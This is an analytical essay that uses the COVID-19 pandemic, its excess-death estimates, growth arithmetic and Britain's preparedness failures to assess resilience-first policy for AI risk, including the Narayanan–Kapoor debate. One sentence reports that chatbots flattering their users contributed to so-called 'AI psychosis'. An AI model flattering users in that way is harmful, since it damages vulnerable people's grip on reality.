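# COVID-19 as a test of whether societies can adapt to novel, fast-moving threats, including those enabled by AI

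## The pandemic in outline, and the quantities used to describe it

Some writers on AI policy argue for a resilience-first strategy, in which society responds to dangerous AI capabilities mainly by getting better at absorbing and adapting to harm, and only secondarily by restricting access to them. They assume that societies can notice a new threat, respond in time and keep up as it changes. The pandemic of COVID-19, the respiratory disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, is the best-documented recent case in which nearly every society had to try this at once.

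### From the first cases to the end of the emergency

The first known cases appeared in December 2019 in Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people in central China. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia there on 31 December. (This date is calculated from WHO (2023), the transcript of a press conference on 5 May 2023, at which Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said the agency had learned of the cluster 1,221 days earlier.) On 30 January 2020, when countries outside China had reported fewer than 100 cases in total, Tedros declared a public health emergency of international concern, then the highest level of alert under international law. WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic in March.

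The main events of the next two years, in order:

- **First lockdowns.** China closed off Wuhan on 23 January 2020, and Italy ordered Europe's first national lockdown on 9 March.
- **First vaccine authorisations.** Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020 and the United States followed on 11 December; Russia and China had begun giving vaccines earlier, before large trials had finished.
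- **Alpha.** British scientists identified this faster-spreading variant (a version of the virus with mutations that change how it behaves) in late 2020, and it drove a wave in Europe that winter.
- **Delta.** This variant, first found in India, fed a catastrophic wave there in the spring of 2021 and became dominant worldwide later that year.
- **Omicron.** Scientists in southern Africa reported it in November 2021, and by early 2022 it had displaced Delta almost everywhere.

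Tedros ended the emergency on 5 May 2023, on the advice of a committee of experts. The committee's reasons were that deaths were falling, fewer patients needed hospital or intensive care, and most people had some immunity, according to *COVID-19 no longer constitutes public health emergency of international concern* (2023), from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. By then health services had given more than 13.3 billion vaccine doses. The virus kept circulating. Tedros said it had killed someone every three minutes in the week before the announcement, counting only the deaths WHO knew about (Global Issues, *WHO chief declares end to COVID-19 as a global health emergency*, 2023).

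### The toll

When the emergency ended, WHO's running total stood at 6,921,614 deaths. That is the number governments had reported as COVID-19 deaths, and it is far too low. Epidemiologists prefer to work with excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected had there been no pandemic:

excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths

If a country would normally have had 100 deaths in some period and had 140, the excess is 40, whatever the death certificates say.

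Two research groups have produced leading global estimates for 2020 and 2021. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) presents WHO's estimates. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* (Schumacher, Kyu and colleagues, 2024) presents those of the Global Burden of Disease study, a long-running project centred on the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle. WHO has since extended its count to the end of 2023 in *World health statistics 2026 a visual summary* (2026).

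| Measure | Period | Deaths (millions) | 95% uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to WHO | 2020–21 | 5.42 | n/a |
| Excess, Msemburi and colleagues | 2020–21 | 14.83 | 13.23–16.58 |
| Excess, Schumacher and colleagues | 2020–21 | 15.9 | 14.7–17.2 |
| Reported to WHO | 2020–23 | 7.0 | n/a |
| Excess, WHO | 2020–23 | 22.1 | not given |

The best current estimate of deaths for the whole period is about three times the reported number. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wang, Paulson and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons for the gap. Most reporting systems record a COVID-19 death only after a positive test, so they miss deaths in places with few tests, which early in 2020 included care homes in rich countries. Many countries also keep poor records of deaths from any cause. Doctors have no agreed rule for when to attribute an infected person's death to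 the infection, and some governments seem to have had political reasons for a low count. The pandemic also raised deaths from other illnesses, because people put off treatment, and lowered deaths from road accidents and influenza, because people had fewer accidents and caught less influenza.

The gap between excess deaths and confirmed COVID-19 deaths exists even in countries with good records. The United States had roughly 480,000 excess deaths in 2020 against 350,000 confirmed COVID-19 deaths, according to Our World in Data's *Excess mortality during the Coronavirus pandemic (COVID-19)*. Worldwide, the gap grew from nearly one additional death for every reported one in 2020 to about nine by 2023, which WHO attributes largely to the decline in testing.

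Excess deaths have weaknesses too, because the expected number always comes from a model. For Germany, Msemburi and colleagues first estimated 195,000 excess deaths, then 122,000 after correcting an adjustment to the pre-pandemic data that had lowered the expected trend. In much of the world, the observed number also has to be estimated. Only 100 countries had monthly national death counts for the period, including just 6 of the 47 in WHO's African region. For most of the others, the team predicted deaths from data such as the share of tests that came back positive, the strictness of containment measures and the historic rate of diabetes. India had the largest estimated excess of any country, at 4.74 million, but the range is 3.31 to 6.45 million because the team had figures for only 17 of the country's 36 states and territories.

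This is also why the two leading estimates differ. The groups used different models of what would have happened without the pandemic and different ways of filling gaps in the data. Their ranges overlap, and the difference of about a million deaths matters little. The published ranges probably understate the uncertainty, though. IHME's later estimate of 15.9 million falls outside the range of its earlier one, by Wang and colleagues, which was 18.2 million (17.1 to 19.6 million) for the same two years.

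The total does not separate deaths caused by the virus itself from deaths caused by disrupted care or the side effects of restrictions. Msemburi and colleagues point to countries such as Australia, Japan and New Zealand, which had low infection rates and low excess mortality, and infer that in many countries COVID-19 directly caused most of the excess. IHME's *Global Burden of Disease 2023* (2025) attributes 18 million deaths in 2019–2023 to the disease itself. Compared with WHO's total of 22.1 million, that is consistent with this inference, although the two numbers come from different models. WHO gives indirect deaths more weight in the first year. On balance, infection seems to have caused most of the excess deaths, but the remainder is substantial and poorly measured.

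The timing of the deaths matters for any argument about adaptation, because most of the excess deaths in the first two years came after vaccines existed. Of the 14.83 million total, 4.47 million occurred in 2020 and 10.36 million in 2021. In many populous countries that had largely avoided the virus until then, infections rose faster than vaccination.

The toll was also very uneven. Over those two years, deaths were 22% above the expected level in the Americas, nearly double that level in Peru, and close to it in WHO's Western Pacific region, which includes China, Japan and Australia. Msemburi and colleagues warn against using such figures to rank governments' performance, because age structure, population density, the variants in circulation and the public's own behaviour also affect them.

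The same team estimates that excess deaths equaled 0.06% of the world's population in 2020 and 0.13% in 2021. The 1957 influenza pandemic killed about 0.04% of the world's population, and the 1968 pandemic about 0.03%. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed about 1%, which would be 75 million people in the 2020 population, or roughly five times the toll of COVID-19's first two years.

None of these totals was available in time to guide decisions, so governments had to rely on faster, rougher measures. Wang and colleagues show that American death records take about 20 weeks to become nearly complete. At the end of 2025, only 18% of countries were reporting mortality data to WHO within a year, according to its *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026).

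### Reproduction numbers, doubling time and fatality rate

The basic reproduction number, R0 ("R nought"), is the average number of people one case infects at the start of an outbreak, when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. Early estimates for the original strain of SARS-CoV-2 mostly fell between 2 and 3. Rt is the same average at a later time t, when immunity and changes in behaviour have affected transmission. Cases grow when Rt is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. For cases of a disease with an R0 of 3 to shrink, a society must prevent more than two-thirds of the infections that would otherwise occur, through immunity, precautions or both.

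Rt contains no information about speed. For that one needs the doubling time, T, the time in which the number of cases doubles. If T stays constant, an outbreak that starts with N0 cases has reached, after a time t,

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

If an outbreak of 100 cases doubles every three days, it doubles seven times in three weeks and reaches 12,800 cases (100 × 2^7). Two more weeks at the same rate would bring it to about 325,000. No real epidemic grows this fast for long, because people become more cautious and fewer are left to infect, but the formula describes the early phase well, and that is when delay does the most harm. At this rate, a government that acts a week later faces about five times as many cases.

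The link between the two quantities is the interval between one person's infection and the infections that this person causes. Suppose for simplicity that it is always five days. Cases then multiply by Rt every five days, and

T = 5 × ln 2 / ln Rt

where ln is the natural logarithm. An Rt of 3 gives a doubling time of a little over three days, an Rt of 1.5 about eight and a half days, and an Rt of 1.1 more than a month. Starting from 100 cases, three weeks at an Rt of 3 leads to about 10,000 cases and three weeks at 1.5 to about 550. Halving transmission thus cuts the outbreak by far more than half.

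Extra capacity helps much less against this kind of growth. If a hospital system doubles its beds, or a health department doubles its contact tracers, demand overtakes the new capacity after one more doubling time, which is three days in the example. Extra capacity provides a useful amount of time only where something else is already slowing the spread.

The infection fatality rate is the share of infected people who die. It is hard to measure because many infections are never diagnosed. Dividing reported deaths by the 765 million cases reported by the day the emergency ended gives 0.9%, but both deaths and cases were undercounted, and the figure combines periods before and after vaccination. Most estimates for the period before vaccines were between about 0.5% and 1%, with higher rates in some of the oldest populations. The rate changes with medical care, prior immunity and the variant in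 circulation, and the risk of death rises exponentially with age, as Our World in Data notes. Even with a fatality rate below 1%, the virus could kill millions because it infected so many people.

Together these quantities show why deaths are a poor warning signal. If the fatality rate is 1% and death comes three weeks after infection (both round numbers), the first 100 infections lead to one death, on about day 21. If infections double every three days, there are 12,800 by the time that person dies, and it is too late for any lockdown to prevent most of the deaths those infections will cause.

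### Spread before symptoms

An old and cheap way to stop an infectious disease is to find the sick, isolate them, and monitor the people they have met. This worked against SARS, which spread in 2002 and 2003 and was caused by a coronavirus closely related to the one that causes COVID-19. SARS patients passed on the virus mainly once they were visibly ill, often when already in hospital, so isolating them at that point was early enough to prevent most transmission.

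People with COVID-19 could infect others a day or two before their symptoms began, and some infected people never developed symptoms. If p is the share of transmission that comes from people without symptoms, then perfectly isolating everyone who fell ill as soon as symptoms began would still leave a reproduction number of p × R0. With an R0 of 3 and a p of 40%, that number is 1.2, so the epidemic keeps growing. Isolating the sick can succeed alone only if p is smaller than 1/R0, which is one-third in this example, and p would have to be lower still in practice because real isolation is never perfect or immediate.

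Temperature checks at airports miss infected travellers who do not yet have symptoms. Case counts from clinics also reflect the outbreak as it was several days earlier, which is a large error when cases double every three days. That leaves two kinds of response. Health services can find infected people before they show symptoms, which takes many tests and contact tracing that moves faster than the virus. Otherwise, a government must ask everyone to behave as though they might be infected, a burden that falls mostly on people who are not infected.

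## Resilience, adaptation and prevention as strategies for AI risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for meeting AI risk mainly with resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. Such technologies take decades to transform societies because organisations are slow to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks from AI and reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI.

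### What resilience means

Their definition comes from two legal scholars at Arizona State University. Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, sort the ways of governing a new technology by two questions: whether an approach works before harm occurs or after it, and whether it lets the technology go ahead by default. That gives four approaches, each with an example of where it fits best:

| | Permissive | Prohibitive |
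|---|---|---|
| Before harm | Risk analysis (a new chemical) | Precaution (genetic modification of a flu virus) |
| After harm | Resilience (artificial intelligence) | Liability (a self-driving car accident) |

In risk analysis, regulators use data to estimate how likely and severe the harms are, then reduce them to an acceptable level. This works for a chemical that a laboratory can test, but fails when nobody has the data. Precaution means holding a technology back until its makers have shown that it is safe, which loses whatever good it would have done in the meantime. Liability deters carelessness by making those who cause a harm pay for it, but victims often cannot prove the cause, and a small company may be unable to pay.

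Marchant and Stevens define resilience most simply as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They divide it into two parts. When a storm hits an electricity network, for example, one part is how few homes lose power, and the other is how quickly the company reconnects those that do. The system need not return to its exact previous state, as long as it keeps its core functions.

Resilience is in the "after harm" row because people use it only once something has gone wrong, but nearly all of the 14 legal tools that Marchant and Stevens list for it must be set up in advance. These include stockpiles of medicines, backup systems, switches that disable a malfunctioning product, monitoring of products already on sale, and authority for agencies to act quickly in an emergency. Without that authority, a response can be very slow, because many major American regulations take six to eight years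 to make.

Marchant and Stevens prefer precaution to resilience where the likely harm is serious and irreversible, as with research that makes the H5N1 influenza virus more contagious or more harmful. They put AI under resilience because, in 2017, they judged the danger from superintelligent AI to be "diffuse and distant". Someone who rates the danger higher can accept their scheme and still put AI under precaution. An AI system that helped a user make a more contagious flu virus would belong to two categories in the table.

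Narayanan and Kapoor quote this definition and widen it by counting any sudden change in what attackers can do as a shock. Examples include the theft of a powerful model and the release of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Resilience then means making harm less likely after such a shock, as well as less severe. Checks on who orders synthetic DNA therefore count as a resilience measure, even though they stop an attack before it hurts anyone. Governments pursue nonproliferation by controlling who gets the AI capability, and resilience by intervening at any point afterwards.

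### The case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four categories:

- **Society in general.** Protecting the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Groundwork for defence.** Funding research on risks, requiring developers of high-stakes systems to be transparent, and building technical expertise in government.
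- **Measures that help however AI develops.** Early warning systems, defences against known risks, incentives for defenders to use AI, mandatory reports of harmful incidents, and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Measures that help if AI is a normal technology.** More competition, including through open-weight models, wide availability of AI for defence, and several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three "no regret" policies and hope that people who disagree about the future of AI can agree on them. The dispute is about the fourth, and they acknowledge that spreading powerful AI widely could make a superintelligent system harder to control, if anyone builds one. They still advise governments to pursue these measures, but cautiously, and to improve their readiness to change course if AI develops differently. That readiness is limited for open-weight models,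 because nobody can control how a model spreads after its release.

Their case against nonproliferation has two main parts. The first is that governments could not enforce it. Typical measures are export controls on chips, licences for building or distributing powerful models, and bans on open-weight models. But many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and a rich company or a state can easily afford to train an advanced model. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost, so a government would have to watch more and more people to maintain the same control. Malicious actors would also ignore the licensing rules.

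The second part of the argument is that relying on nonproliferation makes a society fragile. If protection depends on a single barrier, one leak of a model's parameters can remove all of it, and a government that trusted the barrier will probably have neglected other defences. With only a few models on the market, one flaw can also expose everyone who uses them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the 2000s, when worms (malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) could spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Fewer developers would also mean fewer researchers with the access that safety work requires.

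Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attackers have to act. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they expect more from email filters, browser protections and staff training than from models that refuse harmful requests. Similarly, they argue that because information about biological weapons is already online, the useful controls are those on dangerous materials and equipment. This is convincing only if AI adds little to what an attacker could do with that information alone, an increase known as uplift. On cyberattacks, they think automated searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders, who can scan their own systems first, but they make this judgement conditional on the present balance between attack and defence.

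### Adaptation alongside limits on AI

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also expect limits on AI capabilities to become less effective as training gets cheaper. The computing for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. But they conclude, more modestly, that adaptation should complement such limits rather than replace them.

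They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. To show where it can act, they divide the path to harm into five steps: development, diffusion (the capability reaches users), use, initial harm and impact. Limits on capabilities act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three, with a different kind of response for each:

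| Response | Purpose | Against deceptive emails to a company's staff | Against cyberattacks on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make harmful use harder or more costly | Keep staff contact details private | International agreements on prosecuting attackers |
| Defence | Stop or reduce the initial harm | Train staff; let few people see sensitive files | AI tools that find and repair software flaws |
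| Remedy | Limit the damage that follows | Plant false documents among the real ones | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid |

By analogy, vaccination against a virus is defence and intensive care is remedy.

Because AI keeps changing, Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps:

1. Society identifies and assesses the risks. Some information is available before a system exists, from reports of large training runs, and more comes from tests before release, from data on use and from incidents.
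2. It looks for possible responses and compares their costs and effects.
3. It puts the best ones into practice and measures whether they work, which leads into the next round.

They use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to go through this cycle. Marchant and Stevens word it differently, but the two ideas are compatible, since a society that completes the cycle quickly will usually limit harm better.

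Knowing about a risk and how to respond to it does not guarantee that a society will act. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some damage could become permanent if it goes unchecked even briefly. They therefore recommend staged release, in which a company gradually widens access to a new system so that others have time to adapt. On this view, limiting AI's diffusion can strengthen resilience, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor believe that such limits, with few exceptions, weaken it.

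### The 2026 exchange over extraordinary measures

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the American journalist Derek Thompson compared the "normal" view with its rivals and found that much of the economic evidence supported the "normal" view. Unemployment was still under 5%, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable. But he disagreed with that view about the dangers. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say Thompson argues that AI systems develop capabilities, and with them risks, that even their developers do not foresee. They say he thinks this justifies "extraordinary" government action, including restrictions on what companies may release, but complain that he leaves the measures vague.

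Emergent dangers are a problem for resilience because people can build specific countermeasures only against threats they have thought of. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that powerful technologies, from cars to social media, have always had unpredictable effects on society. Chatbots that flatter their users have contributed to what the press calls "AI psychosis", which surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many predicted has not materialised. This suggests that surprises are normal, though not necessarily harmless, and it favours general preparations over plans for one predicted threat.

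Kapoor and Narayanan's main reply to Thompson is that restrictions delay access to AI capabilities only briefly. People can download open-weight models or pay to use the leading companies' models, so publicly available capabilities trail the most advanced ones by "at most a few months, not years". Limits on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. For a longer delay, governments would have to control which models, and perhaps which research, anyone may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure more extraordinary the more it rests on anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. They recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software for fear that it would help criminals. Court rulings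 and later executive decisions removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

The value of a few months depends on what defenders can do with them. A software company can often repair a known flaw in that time. Replacing outdated computers in every hospital takes much longer. Britain authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine in record time, but that was still 11 months after WHO learned of the outbreak. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that tests before a model's release could give defenders more time. They may therefore be closer to Thompson on mild and temporary measures than the exchange suggests.

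More importantly, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisational adoption. The economy changes slowly because a company may take years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal can use a new model at once. The case for resilience against misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more and on how well a society has prepared, rather than on slow diffusion. Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the history of computer security, which improved through better software and rewards for reporting flaws, without restrictions on who could use a computer. Programs that find flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited from them. But the transition was painful. For a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping websites, and Kapoor and Narayanan think government action might plausibly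 have reduced the harm. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

The other concession is that governments have invested little in resilience. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan write that the American federal government is not known for competence at such tasks. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency rules and audits. They conclude that governments must get better at ordinary policymaking. A critic could equally conclude that a country without many competent institutions should not rely on resilience as its main defence.

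Other critics reject the "normal" view more completely. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI systems will begin to improve themselves, and will become so capable that present estimates of their limits no longer matter. If that is right, adaptation at the speed of legislatures will probably fail, however much governments invest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also rejects the "normal" view, but argues that its policy conclusions may be correct because AI is abnormal: when adversaries are rapidly getting stronger, defenders must not slow down. The resilience argument should therefore be tested separately from the question of how normal AI is.

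### Six premises

None of these writers lists everything that must be true for resilience to work as the main defence, so the six premises below are reconstructed from their arguments. Someone who wants adaptation alongside limits on AI, as Bernardi and colleagues do, needs only weaker versions of them.

Relying on adaptation assumes that people will notice a threat while it is small. A warning is useless if it comes too late, and how late is too late depends on the threat's doubling time. A three-week delay is disastrous if the threat doubles every three days, but a threat that doubles every 30 days grows by only about 60% in that time. A fast-growing threat that spread undetected for many doubling times would be evidence against this assumption, as would a sound early report that the responsible people did not believe.

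The scaling premise is that countermeasures reach the needed scale. A test that works in one laboratory protects almost nobody. The premise is seriously weakened if an effective countermeasure existed early but most of the people who needed it didn't get it before the harm occurred. Most of the deaths in the COVID-19 pandemic's first two years came after vaccines existed, so the premise needs close examination.

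**The premise of timely action is that those responsible act in time.** Cases where a government knew about a threat and had a usable measure but still waited count against this premise, especially if another government with the same information acted earlier. The need for timely action also creates a tension in the case for resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan object to extraordinary measures partly because such measures restrict people on the basis of anticipated harm. But when a threat doubles every few days, any effective response also has to restrict people on that basis, because the best time to act has passed by the time the harm is plain to everyone.

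**The defence changes as fast as the threat.** Evidence against this premise would be a pattern of updates that each arrived after the threat had changed again. A change in the threat is not enough on its own, since a good defence may still work or may need only a small update.

Adaptation depends on the public cooperating and on authorities keeping the power to act. Many measures fail if people refuse them, and officials cannot use emergency powers that a legislature or court has taken away. Evidence that a society cannot adapt includes widespread refusal of an effective and easily available measure, or a political reaction that leaves the country with fewer legal powers for the next emergency than it had for the last one.

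A strategy of learning from harm accepts some harm and assumes that society can bear it in the meantime. This is why Marchant and Stevens make an exception for serious and irreversible risks. Losses that nobody can repair, or that destroy the ability to respond, would count against the assumption. The pandemic can test it only in part. Societies continued to function, but whether such a toll is acceptable is a moral question that mortality estimates cannot settle. The virus also killed less than 1% of the people it infected in most places, so the pandemic cannot show how societies would cope with a much deadlier one.

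Each of these premises can be true to a greater or lesser degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A society that notices a threat very early can take longer to build up its countermeasures. Evidence against a premise is not evidence for nonproliferation, which depends on other premises, chiefly that governments can find a bottleneck and keep control of it.

### When a failure counts against the strategy

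Resilience is hard to test as a strategy because it includes preparations made in advance. If a country ran out of masks in 2020, a defender of the strategy can say that it had never built the resilience the strategy calls for. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention the old complaint that governments massively underinvest in pandemic prevention. On this reading, the failures of 2020 are an argument for more resilience. This reply has some force, since a fire in a town without a fire brigade is no argument against fire brigades. But if defenders can attribute every failure to too little resilience, nothing could ever count against the strategy.

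Comparing countries that had prepared for a pandemic with countries that had not can help show whether failures during COVID-19 came from a lack of preparation. If the prepared countries did clearly better, failures elsewhere point to missing resilience. If they did not, there is a problem with the resilience strategy, or at least with that kind of preparation. The reason a response failed also matters, because money and planning can fix a shortage of supplies but do much less about a minister's reluctance to order costly measures on uncertain evidence.

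Even where preparation would have worked, it may not have been likely. Marchant and Stevens give an example from Japan, where the nuclear industry apparently failed to stockpile robots that could enter highly radioactive areas because it worried that owning them would make the public think a safety failure was possible. Any government that adopts a resilience-first strategy will meet similar obstacles, so an assessment of the strategy should include them. Narayanan and Kapoor judge nonproliferation by what governments could enforce in practice, allowing for cheating and poor international coordination. By the same standard, resilience should be judged by what governments with ordinary budgets and incentives actually build, including after a warning as large as COVID-19.

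## Novelty: what had been foreseen about COVID-19 and what had not

How much a society can prepare for a threat depends on how new the threat is, and a threat can be novel in three ways. It may be a new instance of a known kind, like each winter's strain of influenza, and then people mostly have to update existing plans and vaccines. It may belong to a known kind but have unexpected properties, so some of the existing plan's assumptions are wrong. Or it may be a new kind of threat, as AIDS largely was when doctors first described it in 1981. Then there is no plan to correct, and the response depends on general strengths such as good laboratories, spare money and competent officials.

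COVID-19 was a known kind of threat with unexpected properties. Such threats are more dangerous than they sound, because existing plans may rest on wrong assumptions. A plan like that can be worse than no plan, since it reassures people.

### What experts had foreseen

SARS-CoV-2 was a new virus, but it belonged to a known family, the coronaviruses. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, examines Britain's preparations in her *Module 1 report* (2024). She rejects the claim of several witnesses and government departments that the pandemic was a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Influenza had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968, 1977 and 2009. This century had also brought four large outbreaks of dangerous infections that stopped short of a pandemic, three of them caused by coronaviruses: SARS in 2002–03 and two outbreaks of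 MERS, which people first caught from camels and which killed about a third of known patients. Jimmy Whitworth, an expert on infectious disease, told the inquiry that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. British officials had rehearsed for emergencies in exercises between 2003 and 2018, but Hallett finds that they learned too little from them.

Planners were less ready for airborne spread, months of restrictions on whole populations, and spread by people without symptoms, although the last of these had many precedents. The table is condensed from one in Hallett's report.

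| Outbreak | Pathogen | Was infection without symptoms widespread? | People infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918, 1957, 1968, 1977, 2009 | Influenza | Yes | Eventually most of the world |
| AIDS, from 1981 | HIV | Yes | 84.2 million |
| SARS, 2002–03 | Coronavirus | No | 8,096 |
| MERS, from 2012 | Coronavirus | Not at first; more reports later | 2,519 |
| Ebola, 2013–16 | Ebola virus | No | 28,616 |
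| COVID-19, from 2019 | Coronavirus | Yes | Most of the world |

The outbreaks without widespread symptomless infection stayed small, and the others reached millions of people. This is roughly as expected, since isolating the sick works only if they do most of the spreading. The list is short and other differences matter too (Ebola spreads by contact), but it suggests that people reasoned wrongly from SARS. SARS was the obvious model for a dangerous coronavirus, but a coronavirus that behaved like it would probably not have caused a pandemic. Anyone planning for a coronavirus pandemic therefore had good reason to assume that people without symptoms would spread the virus.

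Transmission through the air was not new either. Hallett names it as a main route for both influenza and coronaviruses. But in 2020 much official advice stressed clean hands and surfaces, and health authorities were slow to agree that aerosols, the fine particles that stay in the air, were important.

The largest gap in foresight concerned the response itself. Hallett describes the order of 23 March 2020 that confined most people in Britain to their homes as previously unimaginable. Officials had never considered a lockdown or studied its side effects. Two years later, a government board noted that Britain's pandemic risk assessments still did not fully assess such measures, even though lockdown had contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

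Each property of the virus therefore had a precedent, but their combination was unexpected. People can foresee a kind of threat without knowing which virus will cause it. Scientists estimate that about 750,000 undescribed viruses in mammals and birds could infect humans and cause epidemics. Hallett accepts that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown pathogen on this scale.

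### Britain's plan for influenza

Her main finding is that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Influenza headed the government's list of civil emergencies from 2005. Officials usually described each risk with one "reasonable worst-case scenario", but they had two for infectious diseases. The 2019 scenarios assumed that pandemic influenza would kill 820,000 people in Britain and that any other new infection would kill 200. COVID-19 had killed more than 225,000 by June 2023. The government had planned for a pandemic on that scale, but only for one caused by influenza.

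The smaller scenario was based on SARS. An expert committee had called an outbreak of that size likely, but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger one. The health department then treated the SARS-sized outbreak as the whole risk, so nobody prepared for a new virus that was neither influenza nor easy to contain.

Preparing for "the wrong pandemic" was only part of Britain's problem. Even for influenza, planners assumed that half the population would fall ill, and they considered how the country would cope rather than how to prevent it. As a result, Britain had no system for testing people and tracing their contacts that it could expand to pandemic scale. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, conceded that the government had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic "in its tracks". The plan would probably have served the country badly in a severe influenza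 pandemic too.

Officials had heard this criticism well before 2020. A review of the 2009 influenza pandemic warned that people might mistake a single scenario for a prediction. In October 2013, Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, urged the prime minister to use the risk assessment more for prevention. He raised the matter twice more with officials in 2014, and told the inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". Government documents from 2008 to 2019 claimed that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The government did not produce the plan when the inquiry asked for it, and Hallett doubts that it ever existed.

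Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil emergencies unit, defended the approach by arguing that nobody can plan for everything and that her unit did not have the staff to work through several pandemic scenarios. The unit aimed instead to identify general capabilities that the country could quickly adapt to whatever happened. This is a good argument for resilience in principle, but the country had no large-scale testing and tracing capability to adapt.

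Hindsight makes past errors look more obvious than they were, so the strongest evidence in Britain's COVID-19 inquiry is the warnings that people wrote years before the pandemic. They show that Britain knew enough to make a better plan but did not use that knowledge.

### Whether preparedness scores predicted outcomes

Foreign experts rated Britain's preparations highly. In October 2019 two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published the first Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 in six categories: prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes the quality of government and infrastructure. The average was about 40. The United States came first with 83.5, followed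 by Britain (77.9), the Netherlands (75.6), Australia (75.5) and Canada (75.3).

Within months the ranking seemed wrong. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 mostly rich countries by cases, deaths, recoveries and tests up to 15 May 2020. The United States came 32nd, Britain 35th and the Netherlands last. New Zealand came first, though the index had placed it 35th in the world. Countries with higher scores tended to do worse, with a rank correlation of −0.41 between index position and performance. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published studies concluded that the index had failed its first real test. One of them, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, found a weak positive correlation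 (0.31) between countries' scores and their deaths per million up to July 2020.

These early comparisons were unfair to prepared countries. A country that tests widely finds more of its cases and deaths, and high-scoring countries tend to have older populations. Some of the data were also clearly wrong. Abbey and colleagues list a recovery rate of 124% for New Zealand and under 1% for Britain. May 2020 was also very early in the pandemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed Britain and the larger European Union countries for longer. Early on, higher scores went with more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (−0.55).

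The most thorough defence of the index comes from Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They compared 183 countries using IHME's estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. To allow for age, they calculated for each country

ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (American COVID-19 death rate at age i × number of people of age i)

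The sum is the number of people who would have died if each age group had died at the American rate. A country's ratio is its excess deaths divided by that number. Index scores had a weak positive correlation with excess deaths before this adjustment (0.11) and a negative one after it (−0.39). After also adjusting for national income, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average ratio of 1.79. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports a similar change after different corrections. Over each country's first 300 days, a 10% higher score was associated with about 10% fewer deaths, though the range of uncertainty reached zero.

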